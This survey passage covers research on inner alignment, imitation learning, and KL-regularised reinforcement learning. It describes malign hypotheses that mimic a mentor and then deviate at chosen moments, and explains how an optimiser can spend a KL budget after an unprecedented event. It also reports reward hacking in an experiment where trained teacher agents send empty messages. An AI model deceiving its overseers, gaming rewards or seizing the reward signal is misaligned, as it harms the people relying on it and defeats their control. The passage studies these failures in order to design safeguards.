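Cohen presented the paper on the AI Alignment Forum in a post titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), which attracted more than 100 comments. *Inner alignment* is the problem of ensuring that training doesn't select a model, such as a malign hypothesis, that pursues goals of its own.

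Christiano replied with a case in which the mentor is deterministic and there are N equally likely hypotheses, only one of them true. The imitator faces N decisions, each of which could be catastrophic. In all but one, a single false hypothesis disagrees with all the others, including the true one. In the remaining decision, the true hypothesis is the one that disagrees, and all the false ones recommend the same catastrophic action. The imitator can't tell which decision this is, because each time it sees one hypothesis disagreeing with the rest. It can't safely follow the majority or the minority, so it has to query the mentor every time.

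With 1,000 hypotheses, the imitator may need about 1,000 queries because it has to avoid even a single mistake, while a passive forecaster would make at most nine mistakes. Christiano pointed out that the true hypothesis about a person could have a prior weight w below 2 to the power −10¹⁴, so a number of queries proportional to 1/w would be hopelessly large. Cohen agreed that the number can't grow more slowly than 1/w in general, and said that his own bound was worse.

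He argued that real learning would start much faster. Many hypotheses would be wrong about the mentor's first few actions, and each query might eliminate half of them. Eventually the only serious alternatives to the true hypothesis would be malign ones. The number of queries would then depend on the ratio of their weight to that of the true hypothesis.

Christiano doubted that this ratio would be small. If describing an intended model took a trillion bits, he would not be surprised if a malign one took 100 fewer, which would make the ratio about 10³⁰. Cohen guessed that the malign model would be longer, because it has to predict what the mentor would do and also determine when to deviate. Christiano answered that a short program can generate a long one and then run it, so a malign model might be shorter than the model of the mentor it generates.

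Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when malign hypotheses would deviate. One query can refute every malign hypothesis that deviates at that step, so they force the most queries if they deviate at different times. Cohen saw no reason for a malign hypothesis to pass up the most valuable moments just to use up the mentor's time for the others. Christiano replied that a competent planner would avoid a moment when others were likely to trigger a query. He argued that if there were a billion such hypotheses and the mentor could answer only a billion queries, at least one hypothesis should get an opportunity about as good as the billionth best. Cohen answered that the imitator doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous, because a deviation by any hypothesis in the top set triggers queries.

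Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who described deceptive alignment, suggested that malign hypotheses might instead all match the mentor's behaviour until they had displaced the true hypothesis from the top set. By Theorem 2, if α is set to one hundredth of w, the true hypothesis has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever leaving the top set.

In a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy sketched an algorithm that needs fewer queries when there are two actions and all hypotheses are deterministic. It assumes that malign hypotheses have a combined prior weight of at most ε and that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ. The learner starts by discarding every hypothesis with a weight below δ. If the surviving hypotheses all recommend the same action, the learner takes it. If they disagree, it takes the action with more total weight behind it when the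 difference is greater than ε, and makes a query otherwise.

While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the learner queries only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half the weight. After that, each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more. The total number of queries is therefore on the order of ln(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is roughly 100 queries, compared with up to a million under Christiano's argument.

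Christiano agreed that this settled the question for deterministic mentors, and expected a term of order (ε/δ)² for mentors who randomise. He still thought ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Cohen warned that extending the argument to mentors who randomise might not be easy, because error probabilities can tend to zero and still have an infinite sum. The sketch also assumes that any predictor without malign hypotheses is safe. Kosoy herself had noted earlier in the thread that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

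Christiano also asked whether the imitator could keep the probability of a catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the mentor's, where ε is now any small number the designer chooses. Cohen thought so but had not proved it. He was 75 per cent confident that the weakness was in his method of proof, not in the algorithm.

### From ideal Bayesians to neural networks

Hubinger first objected that the paper assumed the problem away by treating the learner as a perfect Bayesian. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that Bayesian updating plays the role of training in the paper, that it could select a malign hypothesis, and that the algorithm limits what such a hypothesis can do. Hubinger accepted this and became more enthusiastic about the work, but he still thought that most of the danger comes from the ways neural network training differs from Bayesian updating. Ordinary training searches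 locally and ends with one network that performs well, so there is no top set to compare it with.

Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Cohen and colleagues mention a 2019 experiment by Menda and co-authors in which deferring to the mentor when several networks disagreed made an imitator more robust, though in an environment that restarts. Hubinger objected that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, so they might all make the same mistake. Cohen conceded this and claimed to have solved the problem only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

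Another commenter pointed out that an imitator can't do much better than its mentor. If other methods produced systems with superhuman abilities, developers would have a strong incentive to abandon imitation. One proposed remedy is to imitate a person who has help from earlier imitators, and to repeat the process many times. Cohen thought the bounds for successive rounds could be combined, but would grow with each round.

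## 2021–2025: Agents that treat their own actions as evidence

The imitator that queries a mentor updates its weights only on the mentor's actions. In a more direct design, which a chatbot can use, an engineer trains a model to predict records of an expert at work, in which actions alternate with observations. The model then acts by drawing each action from its prediction of what the expert would do next. It adds these actions to the history it uses for later predictions, as if the expert had taken them.

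Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show that a sequence model can mistake its own actions for evidence about the world, an error they call *self-delusion*. In their opening example, an imagined chatbot tells a customer that the menu has cheeseburgers. When the customer corrects it, it agrees that the menu has tacos, but it answers "cheeseburgers" again the next time the customer asks.

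### Two boxes and an absent expert

In their main example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows which box has the prize always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert, in which each box is opened half the time and the opened box always contains the prize.

This is enough for a model that only watches. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the prize is in box 1 as

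(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

Now suppose the model replaces the expert. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it updates on this action as it did on the expert's, it will assign probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it picked.

The correct calculation treats the action as an *intervention*, which means that the action did not come from its usual cause, here the expert's knowledge. The model had a 1/2 chance of picking box 1 wherever the prize was, so the probability is

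(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2.

In general, the false posterior multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability that the expert would have taken the action and by the probability of the observation that followed. The correct posterior leaves out the action's probability, so an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them. The mixture agents in earlier sections avoid the problem because their hypotheses take actions as inputs and assign them no probabilities.

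Self-delusion can also break the bound on total prediction error. Suppose the expert opens the wrong box one time in 100, and someone refills the boxes at random after every round. After each random pick, the deluded model assigns probability 0.99 to a prize when the true probability is 0.5. This adds an error of 1.6 nats every round, so the total grows without limit. The bound requires realizability, which fails here because every hypothesis describes an expert choosing the box.

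Treating the action as an intervention corrects the model's belief but doesn't improve its first pick. The model still opens the wrong box half the time, and if that box contained a bomb, a correct belief would not help. Cohen and colleagues' imitator would query the mentor instead of opening a box by itself, because each action has probability zero under one of the two hypotheses.

### When the problem is absent

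Self-delusion requires a hidden cause that influences both the expert's actions and the later observations. If the model's observations include the prize's location, updating on its own action and treating the action as an intervention lead to the same prediction. The two predictions also differ little when observations reveal most of what the expert knows.

The direction of cause and effect matters too. If opening a box caused the prize to appear in it, the model would be right to predict a prize in whichever box it picked. The expert's records would look the same in both cases, so their frequencies alone can't determine which calculation the model should use.

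### The slot machine experiment

Ortega and colleagues ran a small experiment with a slot machine that has five levers. The best lever pays with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which lever is best but pulls it only 60 per cent of the time, and pulls each of the others 10 per cent of the time. The model knows all these numbers but not which lever is best, so each lever starts with a weight of 0.2. After the first pull, the weight on the chosen lever becomes:

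| Result of the pull | Action counted as evidence | Action treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| No reward | 0.33 | 0.08 |

A model that counts its own action as evidence therefore raises its opinion of a lever even when the lever fails to pay.

Each method had three runs of 20 rounds. The model that counted its actions as evidence pulled the best lever 0, 17 and 1 times, and in two runs it mostly repeated a wrong one. The model that treated them as interventions pulled the best lever 14, 8 and 12 times, including 14 of the 15 pulls across the last five rounds of its three runs.

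Three runs are very few, and the published sequences are more repetitive than expected from the stated probabilities. The model's probability of choosing any given lever should never exceed 0.6, yet in one run it chooses the same lever 18 times in a row, which would happen at most about once in 10,000 attempts. The calculation in the table is better evidence for the effect than the runs.

Drawing an action from the corrected mixture amounts to Thompson sampling with the expert's policy in place of the optimal policy. Ortega and colleagues cite results showing that this method converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions. These results are asymptotic and put no bound on the damage the model might do while learning.

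### Teaching a network the difference

A neural network that predicts sequences doesn't have a separate factor for each action that an engineer could remove. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a training method in which the expert knows the hidden facts of each task and the network does not:

1. The network predicts the expert's next action, draws an action from this prediction and carries it out.
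2. The expert reveals what he or she would have done in the same situation. The network incurs a log loss on that action. This is *counterfactual teaching*, because the expert's action never happens.
3. The network predicts the next observation and incurs a log loss on the one that actually follows. This is *factual teaching*.

During training, the network chooses its actions without access to the hidden facts, so its choices are not evidence about them. In the two-box example, the network opens boxes at random and finds a frog instead of a prize half the time, so it learns to predict a prize with probability 1/2. If it had trained only on records of the expert, it would have learned to predict a prize every time.

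DAgger also uses a mentor's labels, but to correct errors in situations that recordings rarely cover, so its advantage over behaviour cloning shrinks as the imitator gets better at predicting the mentor. Self-delusion persists however large the network is and however many recordings it has, because training on the recordings alone teaches it to predict a prize in every box it opens.

The expert must therefore be available during training. If the network's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that contains the network's action doesn't help, because the hidden facts may differ in that recording. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of training from recordings alone. They derived their method mathematically, assuming that the network can represent the ideal predictor, and did not test it on a trained network.

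Chatbots add another difficulty, because the model has to treat a word as an observation if the user wrote it and as an intervention if the model wrote it. With two possible symbols and three past positions, the model has to learn to respond to 64 histories instead of 8, because each symbol can come from either source. If a model's output ends up in the training data for later models as ordinary text, retraining may reinforce its errors.

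### Joint AIXI

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies *joint AIXI*, an agent that counts its actions as evidence but plans for reward instead of imitating an expert. Unlike AIXI, it uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict the whole history, including its own actions. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under the mixture's predictions of percepts. Each action shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it.

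Researchers had usually assumed that this design fails, but had not proved it. The difficulty is that joint AIXI's own behaviour is not among its hypotheses. Its hypothesis class contains every process whose probabilities a program can approximate increasingly well from below. No process in this class can compute the best action under a mixture of them all. The process that generates the true history, including the agent's actions, is therefore outside the class, and realizability fails even if the environment is very simple.

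Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about which actions joint AIXI takes, so they consider the worst possible sequence of actions. In their example, the environment repeats each action as the next percept. A person would soon notice this, but for some action sequences, joint AIXI's mixture never comes to predict the repeated action with consistently high probability. The probability it gives to the whole series of percepts tends to zero, so its total log loss grows without limit. For AIXI's own mixture, the prediction bound keeps the total loss finite.

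This shows that the usual guarantee doesn't carry over, but it doesn't show that joint AIXI fails in practice. The harmful action sequences are incomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one.

Some programs in Solomonoff's mixture stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Dividing each probability by their sum corrects this. For example, if the probabilities are 0.60 for the correct symbol and 0.03 for the other, dividing both by 0.63 raises the first to about 0.95. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this correction, the mixture's probability for the correct next percept tends to 1 in any deterministic environment that never stops, whatever actions the agent takes. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Whether anything similar holds for random environments is an open question, and they think it unlikely.

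They also describe a mixture in which only percepts change the weights, much as in Ortega and colleagues' remedy. Its probabilities are always at least a constant fraction of those of AIXI's usual mixture, so its total prediction error again has a finite bound for every environment in AIXI's class. Both results concern predictions of the consequences of actions the agent takes, so they don't protect it from traps.

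### Agents that include themselves in the world

Meulemans and colleagues deliberately let an agent treat its own actions as evidence. Each of its hypotheses is a *universe* that describes the agent's own policy and its environment together. One reason is that existing sequence models work in a similar way and don't easily allow interventions. Another is that an agent's action can be evidence about the world, for instance if another agent runs the same program.

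Suppose two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each agent starts with a weight of 0.1 on the other being an exact copy and 0.9 on its being independent. Cooperating has the higher expected value once the weight on the copy exceeds one half. If each agent gives an independent opponent a probability of 1/2 of defecting in each of the first four rounds, every mutual defection doubles the odds that the other is a copy, and four of them raise the odds from 1:9 to 16:9. The agents therefore defect four times and cooperate from then on.

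The agents are right to treat their actions as evidence here, because the same program determines both players' moves. In the two-box example, by contrast, nothing connects the model's pick to the location of the prize. An agent that allows for both kinds of universe can learn which kind it is in. Suppose it gives weight 0.9 to a universe where an expert chooses the boxes and 0.1 to one where the choices are random. If the choices are in fact random, the agent initially expects a prize with probability 0.95, but the first frog it finds rules out the expert. Its total expected error is at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, however many rounds it plays.

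The general theorem requires the true universe to have positive prior weight, which Meulemans and colleagues call a *grain of truth*. This is realizability for the agent and its environment together. They also assume a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning the mixture gives every possible history a positive probability. Without this, the agent couldn't evaluate an action it was certain it would never take. The mixture satisfies this second assumption if it includes one universe where everything happens at random.

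Under these assumptions, the mixture's predictions of the agent's future actions and percepts converge to the truth with probability 1. The usual bound on expected total error also holds from the first step.

The main result about behaviour concerns repeated games in which the players see each other's actions. For any ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, every agent plays a best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs assign nearly correct probabilities to the future course of play. Meulemans and colleagues call this a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. The theorem does not estimate how long the agents take to reach it, and they may still have false beliefs about actions they never take. How they play also depends on their priors. The two identical agents would have defected forever if they had given too little initial weight to the other being a copy.

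None of these results limits harm, because an agent stuck in one of Kosoy's traps can still predict its future correctly.

### Putting the agent on its own list

Realizability is especially hard to satisfy here because the agent's policy depends on its list of hypotheses. If a designer adds a universe containing that policy to the list, the mixture changes, and the best policy may change with it. The new policy may then be missing from the list.

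Meulemans and colleagues solve this by letting the programs that describe universes consult an *oracle*, an idealised source of answers that no program could compute. A program can query whether the mixture gives a particular next bit a probability above some number p. The mixture includes the programs that make these queries, so its predictions depend on the oracle's answers, which must in turn agree with those predictions. They prove that such a consistent oracle exists. A program can then describe an agent that uses the mixture, so the list includes universes containing such agents.

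An earlier construction, the *reflective oracle*, answers questions about individual programs. If a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies, any fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, so that the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2.

The newer oracle limits how many times a program may query it before each output, so its agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and they must all share the same prior. Reflective oracles allow unlimited planning and different priors, but they assign an arbitrary output to programs that never finish. An algorithm can approximate some reflective oracles with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an important advantage, though they point out that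 the resulting agent still needs unlimited computing power.

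## 2024: Rewarding an agent while holding it close to an imitator

A model that acts by predicting an expert can do about as well as the expert, but it isn't trained to do better. Developers of language models usually start with such a predictor, called the *base model*, and fine-tune it with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward responses more likely. The reward often comes from a second model trained on people's preferences. That model makes mistakes, and an agent that maximises its score tends to exploit them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) recounts a 2023 finding by Gao and co-authors that true performance starts to fall if training moves the agent too far from the base model.

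The usual precaution is *KL regularisation*, a penalty for diverging from the base model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the quantity to maximise as

expected reward − β · KL(π‖base),

where π is the agent's policy and β sets the size of the penalty. KL(π‖base) averages ln(π/base) over the responses that π produces, and it adds up over the tokens of a long response.

### Why the penalty looks like a guarantee

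For a single prompt, the best policy under this objective multiplies the base model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose β = 0.1 and the base model gives a bad response a probability of one in a million. If that response scores 0.5 more than all the others, its probability rises by a factor of about 148, to one in 6,700. If the base model gives a response zero probability, the agent can never produce it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the policy as having to "pay" to make unlikely responses more probable.

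A designer can also set a fixed limit, or *KL budget*, on the total divergence. Making a one-in-a-million response certain takes 13.8 nats. With a budget of 1 nat, the agent can raise that response's probability to at most 9.5 per cent. A tight budget therefore seems to keep the agent from doing something terrible if the base model imitates people who would never do it.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this reasoning fails for an advanced agent when the base model is a Bayesian imitator. The first difficulty is that KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The prediction bound limits KL(mentor‖base), and the budget limits KL(π‖base), but safety depends on KL(π‖mentor).

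Suppose the mentor never presses a certain button, and the base model gives pressing it a probability of 1/1000. The base model's error is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the base model exactly receives no penalty, but its divergence from the mentor is infinite because it sometimes presses the button.

### Little constraint in new situations

The main theorem uses Solomonoff's mixture ξ as the base model. Mentors take the first k actions, and the mixture learns from them. An agent then tries to maximise a utility function U, such as total reward scaled between 0 and 1, while staying close to the mixture's predictions of what the mentors would do.

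Let E be an event that has never happened before, and suppose it happens now, after history h. Choose any target v below the highest value that the agent could expect under the mixture. Theorem 1 states that some policy has a value above v, while its total divergence from the mixture over the rest of its life, whatever it observes, is less than

(d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h))) · ln 2 nats.

(The published statement divides by ln 2 instead, which gives a looser bound, but the proof establishes this one.) The four terms are lengths in bits:

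- K(U) is the length of the shortest program that computes the utility function.
- K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event.
- K(v·ξ(h)) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the target value multiplied by the mixture's probability for the history. A search for a good policy needs this number to know when to stop.
- d is a small constant for the code that runs the search and joins the pieces together.

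The proof resembles Leike and Hutter's construction of a dogmatic prior. Any program on the mixture's list has a second version that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy with a value above v and follows it. If Δ is the sum of the four lengths, the second version is at most Δ bits longer than the first, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times as large. The two make the same predictions until E happens, so no data from the mentors before then can change the ratio of their weights.

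Every program has such a second version, and together these versions hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the mixture's weight. So when E happens, the mixture gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-value policy gives it. The natural logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the mixture's is then at most Δ ln 2, which is the bound.

Suppose the utility function takes 10 bits, the event 15, the number 25 and the constant 50, for a total of 100. The mixture then gives the switch to the high-value policy a probability of at least 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30). An imitator that sampled from the mixture might never make this switch, but an optimiser can make it with certainty while adding at most 69.3 nats of KL divergence from the mixture. Over a million remaining actions, that averages 0.00007 nats per action. A limit of 0.001 nats per action would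 allow the agent 1,000 nats in total, more than fourteen times what it needs.

With a penalty instead of a budget, the agent weighs a penalty of 69.3β against the reward it would gain from the switch. If the switch adds 0.5 reward per step over a million steps, β must be above about 7,200 for the penalty to exceed the gain. But at that β, a harmless improvement that takes one nat must also raise total reward by about 7,200 to be worthwhile.

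The agent can copy the mixture without using any of its budget until a simple unprecedented event occurs, then use the whole budget at once. More training data doesn't help much. After a million steps, "the billionth step" is still unprecedented and easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event yet to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A safe budget can therefore grow only extremely slowly as data accumulate.

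Theorem 1 shows that a high-value policy exists within a small budget. Whether that policy is harmful depends on the utility function. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with agents that could get nearly maximal reward only by taking control of the reward signal and preventing people from intervening. The theorem doesn't show that a practical training method would find the policy, and it applies only if the list of hypotheses includes the programs that switch. Solomonoff's list includes them, but a short list of plausible human policies might not.

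Using *total variation distance* instead doesn't solve the problem. This measure adds up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so it permits a small chance of an action even if the base policy never takes it. Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimiser under this constraint raises the probability only of actions that maximise expected utility, the actions the constraint is supposed to hold back. This is true even if the base policy is the mentor's own.

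### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without fine-tuning. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral was the base model for the teacher and also wrote the student's replies. DistilBERT, a smaller model that classifies sentiment, rated how positive each reply was, and the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on that rating. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

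The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, as companies usually do. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty hardly mattered, and when they raised the penalty, the agent never learned anything. So they built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole episode. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned far less reward than the others.

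The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. These tended to produce empty replies from the student, which DistilBERT rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each. Because every reply earned a reward and the transcript had a fixed length, many empty replies could earn more in total than a few cheerful ones. The 20-nat agent used much of its budget in the first few turns to establish this pattern. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so further silence added little to the divergence. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. The 10-nat agent's budget was too small to ensure silence, but it used almost all of it to make silence more likely.

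GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the agent with less training pressure:

| Preferred teacher | Other teacher | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model | 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent | 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points. The researchers then trained the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. Empty messages made up about the same share of the 10-nat agent's turns as before, and a larger share of the 20-nat agent's. The average divergence per token had halved, but the behaviour was no closer to the base model's. Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers track the total divergence instead of the average.

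A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the base model would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student's remarks, so they infer, without measuring it, that the agent was further from the people in the training data than from the model of those people. The experiment also does not test one step of the theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. Mixtral may also have continued the silence because language models often repeat patterns in their input, rather than because it was appropriately uncertain about a new situation.

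### A more cautious base policy

The proposed remedy replaces the mixture with the pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis in its top set. By Theorem 4, if the true hypothesis about the mentor is in the top set, every policy within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is also within that budget of the mentor. This holds because the imitator's probability for an action is never higher than the mentor's, so dividing by it instead never makes the penalty smaller. As before, a small enough threshold α makes it very likely that the true hypothesis never leaves the top set.

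A hypothesis that switches after an unprecedented event can no longer help the optimiser. The true hypothesis gives a forbidden action zero probability, so no other hypothesis can raise the minimum above zero. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The agent is then only as safe as one with the same budget around the mentor's real policy. The protection is complete only for actions the mentor never takes. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of making a fatal mistake in some situation, a budget of 1 nat could still let the agent make that mistake up to 9.5 per cent of the time.

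There may also be no policy within the budget. In the amber light example, the imitator gave braking a probability of 0.05 and accelerating 0.10, a total of 0.15. The closest policy that always acts brakes a third of the time and accelerates two thirds of the time, with a divergence of −ln 0.15, or 1.9 nats. If each action had a probability of zero under some hypothesis in the top set, the divergence would be infinite for every policy.

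The agent must therefore be able to decline to choose an action, and preferably query a mentor instead. It incurs no penalty if it acts and queries exactly as the pessimistic imitator would. Giving unfinished episodes a utility of zero would encourage it to act whenever the budget allows. Cohen and colleagues are encouraged by the theorem that the pessimistic imitator's query probability tends to zero, but it concerns the imitator acting on its own, not an optimiser that may seek out unfamiliar situations.

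They did not test the remedy in an experiment, because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator. An ensemble of models might help, but they are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour would limit what a more capable agent could achieve.

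### Other ways the penalty can fail

Kwa and colleagues identify a separate problem that arises even when the base model is perfectly trustworthy. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a score of a million to responses that the base model produces once in a billion times. Raising their frequency to one in 100,000 adds 10 to the average reward but only 0.00008 nats of divergence from the base model. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough to offset their size, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence and are no more useful than the base model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty on divergence does improve true quality.

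The two reward models tested appeared mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. The highest-scoring text found by direct search was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The tests measured the rewards and did not measure the errors in them separately.

Real imitators may also be less uncertain in new situations than Theorem 1 assumes. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict continuous actions, such as the movements of a robotic hand. Away from the demonstrations, the networks' predicted variance fell almost to zero when it should have grown. This makes the penalty for differing from the network much larger. If the agent's average action differs from the network's by 0.1, the difference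 adds 0.5 nats to the penalty when the network's standard deviation is 0.1, and 50 nats when it is 0.01. The agent therefore stays close to predictions that may be poor.

Rudner and colleagues got better results with a reference policy that becomes less certain away from the demonstrations. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) similarly weakens the penalty where the base model's predictions are uncertain, and reports better performance on arithmetic. Both changes give the agent more freedom where the imitator's predictions are least certain. This helps the agent learn, but it is also the kind of freedom that Theorem 1 relies on. By contrast, the pessimistic imitator assigns lower probabilities when it is uncertain.

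### Does the result describe current practice?

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were agents with KL regularisation. Some published training methods have since dropped it. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, removes the KL penalty because such a model has to move far from its starting point. It also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that checks the final answer. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites DAPO and another large-scale example as evidence that the penalty is optional. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) still describes the penalty as common when a program verifies the answers.

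Even developers who include the penalty may not apply the one they intend. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so training programs estimate the divergence from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an accurate estimate of the divergence can still produce incorrect training updates. GRPO, a popular algorithm, adds its estimate directly to the training loss. This ignores how changing the policy changes which responses it samples, so GRPO doesn't optimise the intended objective. In the paper's experiments, subtracting a simple estimate from the reward avoided this error and produced better models. Two of the three alternatives made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

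Theorem 1 therefore describes an idealised version of a method that some developers have dropped and others apply only roughly. Dropping the penalty doesn't answer the argument, because the agent can then pursue high reward without restriction, and safety depends on the reward being right. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* similarly concludes that keeping the penalty limits the damage a wrong reward can do but does not correct the reward.

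Researchers have proposed several alternatives to reduce that damage. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses, and finds that this makes the KL penalty unnecessary. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the training gradient. The gradient penalty did better in most comparisons, especially with weak reward models. With the strongest reward model, periodically resetting the reference policy worked slightly better.

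Stronger regularisation does not always help. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a model trained without a KL penalty exploited its reward less than the base model did. Raising β to 0.3 removed this benefit and reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested penalties on how often an agent visits each state, using four small grid worlds. The researchers looked for a penalty weight that would rank a truly good policy above both a safe but limited one and one that exploited the reward. In one world, no weight achieved this in any of ten runs with any of the penalties.

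*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that is closer to the pessimistic imitator and can be run with existing models. It combines k models, at least s of which are safe, without needing to know which ones. In each round, it draws a response from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. After R rejected responses, it abstains. If one of three models gives a dangerous response a probability of 0.3 and the two safe ones give it zero, the method never accepts that response. The chance that the method outputs an unsafe response is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

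As with the pessimistic imitator, the drawback is that the system sometimes gives no answer. If the probabilities of two safe models out of three overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 35 per cent after ten rounds and 0.5 per cent after fifty. But Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially as responses get longer. Their guarantee also covers one prompt at a time, so the risk can build up over repeated use.

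## 2024–2026: Learning without resets by asking for help

If each of 1,000 decisions has a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is only 37 per cent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore judge a learner by its chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, over its whole life in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). They avoid Bayesian mixtures because posterior weights are hard to compute in complex environments. Instead, they assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class and that the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones.

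### The chance of surviving every step

At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or queries the mentor. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The product of all the payoffs is the agent's chance of survival, and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. Later versions take the logarithm of each product before subtracting, which makes little difference when both products are close to 1.

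The agent never observes payoffs, because people can see whether a crash happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. The usual goal, regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps, would be too weak here because it allows any number of disasters if they become rare enough. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of steps with queries to tend to zero as the planned number of steps, T, increases. The total regret can tend to zero because the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful from the start when T is larger.

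The *local generalisation* assumption connects similar situations. Each input is a point in n-dimensional space. If the agent at one input copies what the mentor would do at another, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. For example, if L = 1 and two X-rays are 0.01 apart, applying the mentor's decision about one to the other adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

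### Too many possible mentors

Local generalisation isn't enough by itself. Suppose L = 1 and an agent will take a million steps but can make only 1,000 queries. Its inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss has decided which of two actions is perfectly safe. The risk of the other action rises from zero at the edges of the section to 0.00005 in the middle, the steepest rise that local generalisation allows.

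A query reveals the safe action in one section and nothing about the others, so the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 of them. Its guesses never improve, because it doesn't observe payoffs. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices with an average risk of 0.000025 each, so its chance of survival is about one in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly survive.

With a million sections, each wrong choice would carry so little risk that even an agent that always chose wrongly would have a 78 per cent chance of survival. The proof therefore makes the number of sections grow faster than the number of queries but more slowly than the number of steps. For any algorithm whose queries become rare, the worst-case regret then tends to 1, the largest possible value, even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

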